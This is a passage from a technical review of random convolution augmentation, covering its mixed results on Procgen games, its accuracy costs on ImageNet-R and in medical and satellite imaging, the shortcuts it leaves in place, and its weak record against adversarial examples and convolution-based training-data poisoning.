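Tests on more games were much less favourable. Procgen is a set of 16 games, including CoinRun, with automatically generated levels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 200 levels of three games and tested them on new levels. Random convolution lowered the average score from 4.3 to 1.2 in BigFish, from 20.3 to 11.0 in StarPilot and from 6.0 to 5.2 in Jumper. Random cropping raised the BigFish score to 6.7 and the StarPilot score to 24.3. But when the team tested CoinRun with unseen visual themes, random convolution helped more than cropping.

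Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran Lee's method on all 16 games. It averaged 78% of the ordinary agent's score on new levels and only 88% on the training levels, so the filters also made the games harder to learn. The settings came from Lee's code and suited CoinRun. Better settings for each game might have reduced the drop in score.

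One explanation is that new Procgen levels differ more in layout than in appearance. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), colour and texture augmentations should therefore fail on Procgen. The images are also only 64 pixels wide, so a random filter could easily hide a small enemy or bullet.

How an agent uses the filtered scenes also matters. PPO divides the probability that the agent now gives to an action by the probability it gave when it chose that action. Suppose an agent has a 0.8 probability of jumping in the original scene but only a 0.2 probability in a filtered copy. If the program filters the scene only after the agent has acted, as Laskin's does, the ratio for jumping is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. PPO then behaves as if the agent had become less likely to jump, although the agent's weights haven't changed.

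Raileanu and colleagues avoid this by calculating the ratio from original scenes only. They use the filtered copies in two added penalties, one for changes in the action probabilities and one for changes in the agent's expected reward. In the three games where they compared the two approaches, random convolution with these penalties did at least as well as ordinary training, while the simpler approach did much worse. But a mismatch between images can't explain the poor results of Lee's own method, because Lee's agents also see filtered scenes while they play, so both probabilities in the ratio refer to the same image.

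*Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several ways of using random convolution in three Procgen games with unseen backgrounds. Laskin's approach averaged 95% of the performance of ordinary training, Lee's 97% and Raileanu's 106%. The best approach, which also changed when augmentation was applied, reached 108%. These effects are much smaller than those in Lee's first CoinRun experiment, where the agents had seen only one background.

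In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) use only unfiltered scenes to teach an agent which actions to choose. In alternate training steps, the part of the network that processes images learns to predict an original scene's features from a filtered copy. On simulated movement tasks, this agent learned about as fast as one trained without random convolution and did significantly better when the scene's colours changed.

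## What does it cost, and what does it leave undefended?

Random convolution can lower accuracy on images like those in the training set, and it protects only against shortcuts based on colour and fine texture. A classifier can still use backgrounds, object positions and added marks as shortcuts. Researchers have hardly tested the method against deliberate attacks.

### Accuracy on ordinary photographs

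The clearest measurement of the trade-off comes from an experiment with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then tested it on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Both RandConv variants used the consistency loss.

| Training method | Ordinary photographs (%) | Renditions (%) | Gap (points) |
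|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.15 | 33.06 | 55.09 |
| RandConv, replacing images | 83.72 | 37.38 | 46.34 |
| RandConv, mixing | 72.70 | 35.75 | 36.95 |

RandConv narrows the gap between scores on photographs and renditions, as Xu and colleagues point out, but with both variants more than half of the narrowing came from lower scores on photographs. The replacing variant narrowed the gap by 8.75 points, of which 4.32 came from better results on renditions and 4.43 from worse results on photographs. The mixing variant narrowed it by 18.14 points, of which 15.45 (85%) came from worse results on photographs. A narrower gap doesn't by itself show that a classifier has improved, since one that guessed at random on both sets would have no gap.

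For a classifier that receives both kinds of image, the same figures imply that the replacing variant reduces total errors only if more than about 51% of the images are renditions. For the mixing variant, the share must exceed 85%.

The large drop in accuracy with mixing is surprising, because Xu and colleagues introduced this variant to protect accuracy on images similar to the training set. The consistency loss may be partly responsible, since it also lowered accuracy on PACS photographs, but they report no ImageNet-R results without it. The same mixing network lost only 1.4 points on PACS photographs after ordinary fine-tuning, but PACS has just seven classes, so a network could easily do well on it and still struggle to tell 200 classes apart.

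A larger network can achieve much the same gain without the loss. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored 36.1% on the renditions and 92.1% on the photographs. The random-filter methods PRIME and Pro-RandConv also caused no loss on images like those used in training.

### When texture is the right cue

Randomising texture will probably reduce accuracy somewhat wherever texture reliably indicates the label. Xu and colleagues warn that ignoring texture may reduce accuracy in fine-grained recognition (telling apart similar classes, such as bird species) when the new images come from the same domain as the training images.

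Burgert and colleagues measured how much classifiers in different fields depend on each cue. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of 15 image collections, five per field, then weakened one cue at a time in the test images, as in their comparison with human observers. Because the collections have different numbers of classes, they rescaled the scores:

relative accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (ordinary accuracy − chance)

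With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, its relative accuracy is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 0.5.

| Kind of image | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | Largest loss | Very small loss | Small loss |
| Medical images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Moderate loss for tissue and blood cells, little for retinas and skin | Large loss in most collections |
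| Satellite and aerial images | Smaller loss than for photographs | Large loss in all five collections | Clear loss |

The satellite results make sense because texture defines many of the classes. A field or residential area has a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline. Colour helps identify land cover, and in skin and tissue images it can be evidence of disease. The only medical collection that didn't depend on colour consisted of chest X-rays, which are already grey.

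RandConv changes colour and fine texture, so it would weaken the cues that these satellite classifiers use most. Even filters of size 1, which only recolour the image, could harm many of the medical classifiers. Burgert and colleagues also cite Lucieri and colleagues, who worked on skin lesions and caution that pushing a network towards shape may be counterproductive in medical imaging. This doesn't contradict the good results on CT and MRI scans, where the task was to outline organs.

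The evidence on fine-grained recognition is mixed. Xu's warning is about classes like the kinds of flower in Flowers102 and the cat and dog breeds in Oxford-IIIT Pet, but the classifiers barely needed texture for either photograph collection. This is possibly because the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture in place, which may be enough to recognise a coat or a petal. RandConv's losses on Living17 support the warning more directly, although the classes there are broad animal groups.

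A classifier can also depend on a cue that becomes less reliable on new data. For example, laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so a colour that indicates disease in one hospital's slides may be less informative in another's. Randomising colour a little could then help, but randomising it completely would also remove the colour information that indicates disease. Burgert's experiments can't show how much randomisation is best, because they removed cues from test images rather than randomising them in training.

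### Shortcuts that random filters leave in place

Random filters leave objects in place, so they don't stop a network from using position as a shortcut. In Geirhos's pictures of stars and moons, the filters would change the colours, but a network could still classify every training image correctly by position alone. The consistency loss would not penalise this, because the object would be in the same place in all three copies of an image.

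The augmentation changes a background's colours but not its layout. A cow's field might turn purple, so green is no longer a clue, but the horizon, the fence and the large patches of grass remain. If nearly all the cows in the training set stand in fields, the classifier can still learn to identify cows by recognising fields, whatever their colour.

Added marks survive in the same way. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes planting such marks to make images useless for training. The method numbers the classes and blends the class number, in handwritten MNIST digits, into each photograph, so an aeroplane gets a 0. Random filters would recolour the digit but largely keep its shape. They might even strengthen this shortcut, since RandConv made a digit classifier much better at recognising digits in new colours over photographic backgrounds.

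Large pretrained models are also vulnerable to marks of this kind. In *SwordBench* (2026), classifiers built on CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP (another model trained on images and text) learned from photographs overlaid with transparent text, with a different word for each class. The benchmark then tests them on combinations of photograph and wrong word that greatly reduce accuracy, such as "church" over a different object. The text does not hide the object, so the classifiers must be using the word as evidence of the class.

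Random filters also do not vary shape, as Choi and colleagues note. If every elephant in the training set is shown from the side, every elephant in the filtered images will be too. A classifier that relies on this pose would work throughout training but fail on an elephant seen from the front.

### Can removing one shortcut make another worse?

Weakening a texture shortcut can increase the errors caused by other shortcuts. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why with a simple linear classifier that adds up evidence from several independent cues. If a cue points to the right class in a share ρ of the training images, the classifier gives it the weight

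*s* = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ))

The classifier labels an image correctly if the cues that point to the right class have more total weight than the other cues.

Suppose that shape points to the right class in 80% of the training images, texture in 98% and background in 85%. Their weights are 1.39, 3.89 and 1.73. Complete randomisation of texture reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other two unchanged. The table gives the totals for images in which the shape points to the right class:

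| Test image | Total before | Total after texture is randomised |
|---|---|---|
| All cues agree | 7.01 | 3.12 |
| Only texture misleads | −0.77 | 3.12 |
| Only background misleads | 3.54 | −0.35 |
| Texture and background mislead | −4.24 | −0.35 |

The classifier now handles misleading textures but fails when only the background misleads, because the correct texture cue no longer outweighs the background. Even so, the lowest total has risen from −4.24 to −0.35. Alavi proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of misleading cues, though it can on others.

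The same pattern appeared in neural networks. Alavi added four shortcuts to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each matched the label in 95% of the training images. An ordinary ResNet-18 scored 99.2% on similar images and 0% on the worst combination of misleading shortcuts. Randomising all four raised the worst score to 70.9%. But randomising one more shortcut while leaving others in place lowered accuracy by an average of 32.7 points on images where that shortcut had matched the correct label and one of the remaining shortcuts matched the wrong one.

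The effect was smaller in more realistic images, which showed birds on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Randomising only the backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. With both randomised, accuracy was 98.2% even on the worst combination.

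None of these experiments used random convolution. On the cats and dogs, it would probably weaken the tint, but the patch and border would stay in place and the stripes would keep their spacing. It also randomises texture less thoroughly than Alavi's edits, which should reduce both the benefit and the side effect. RandConv's replacing variant leaves half of the training images unaltered, and when the same share was left unedited in Alavi's simulations of the linear model, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

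### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly to fool a classifier. Xu and colleagues left the effect of RandConv on such images to future work, and no later study appears to have tested it, so there is no good reason to rely on random convolution as a security measure.

Adversarial training tends to raise a network's shape bias, which is some reason to hope that raising shape bias by other means makes a network harder to fool, but doesn't show that it does. Gavrikov and Keuper mention the correlation and doubt that a higher shape bias is a cure. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden units of adversarially trained networks mostly detected simple, low-level features rather than specialising in shape or texture. This suggests that the resistance to attack may come from something other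 than shape.

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested the related claim for stylised training. They used universal perturbations, which are single noise patterns that fool a network on most images, and let each pixel value change by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for three ResNet-50 networks and for an ensemble that averages their class probabilities.

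| Training images | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under the worst perturbation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1 | 7.5 |
| Stylised images | 60.2 | 7.7 |
| Both | 74.6 | 8.3 |
| Combination of the three networks | 76.0 | 20.4 |

Stylised training gave practically no protection against a perturbation designed for the network itself. Co and colleagues conclude that this training changes which features are vulnerable without making the network less vulnerable overall.

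A perturbation designed for a different network was less effective. The one made for the photograph-trained network caused the stylised network to misclassify 48.3% of images, compared with 39.8% without an attack. This explains why combining the networks helped. But the 20.4% is probably too optimistic, because Co and colleagues tested the combination only against perturbations made for individual networks, and an attacker could design one for all three together.

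RandConv might behave the same way, since it also changes which features a network uses. The classifier no longer uses the random filters after training, so they don't hinder an attacker then.

### Poisoned training data

People who publish images can alter them so that a network trained on them learns a useless rule, usually to stop companies from training on the images without permission. *CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) does this with the same operation as random convolution, but uses it to create a shortcut rather than defend against one. It draws one random filter for each class and applies it to every image of that class, so the filter perfectly predicts the label.

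The filters only blur the images slightly. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, normally scored 94.7% on unaltered test images, but it scored 18.5% when each class's training images had a different filter. When every class had the same filter, it still scored 90.5%, so the blur itself did little harm. The poisoned network had evidently learned to recognise the filters instead of the objects, because its score rose to 99.9% when the test images were filtered in the same way as the training images and fell to 2.5% when the filters were swapped between classes.

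The attack works only when nearly all the training images are poisoned. With 80% of them poisoned, accuracy was 85.6%, about the same as from training on the clean 20% alone.

Sadasivan and colleagues found that passing each batch of poisoned images through random 3 × 3 blur filters during training gave worse accuracy than using no defence. Accuracy on unaltered images was only 9.2% with very mild filters and 13.4% with stronger ones, even though redrawing filters throughout training should make any single filter a poor guide to the label.

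The likely reason is that these filters varied too little. When two filters are applied in a row, the fractions of fine detail they keep multiply. Suppose the filter for cats keeps 90% of the fine detail and the one for dogs keeps 60%. If a second, random filter keeps between 90% and 100%, cats end up with 81% to 90% and dogs with 54% to 60%. These ranges don't overlap, so the amount of fine detail still identifies the class.

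RandConv might do better than these blur filters because its filters vary much more and also mix the colour channels, but Sadasivan and colleagues did not test it. One weakness is that the replacing variant would leave the class filter's blur intact in 62.5% of the training images. It leaves half of the images unaltered, and a quarter of the rest go through filters of size 1, which change the colours but not the blur.

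A defence that treats each pixel differently has worked better. *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) randomly shifts the point from which each pixel takes its colour, by up to two pixels horizontally and vertically and separately for every pixel. Unlike a random convolution, these shifts do not combine with the class filter into another filter that is the same across the whole image. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across four networks rose from 24.9% to 72.4%. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, it rose only from 22.6% to 37.5%, hardly more than the 36.6% from adversarial training.

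Randomness may not be necessary. *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) reports that sharpening the poisoned images and filtering out some frequencies also recovered much of the lost accuracy, raising accuracy by 55% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on 100 ImageNet classes.
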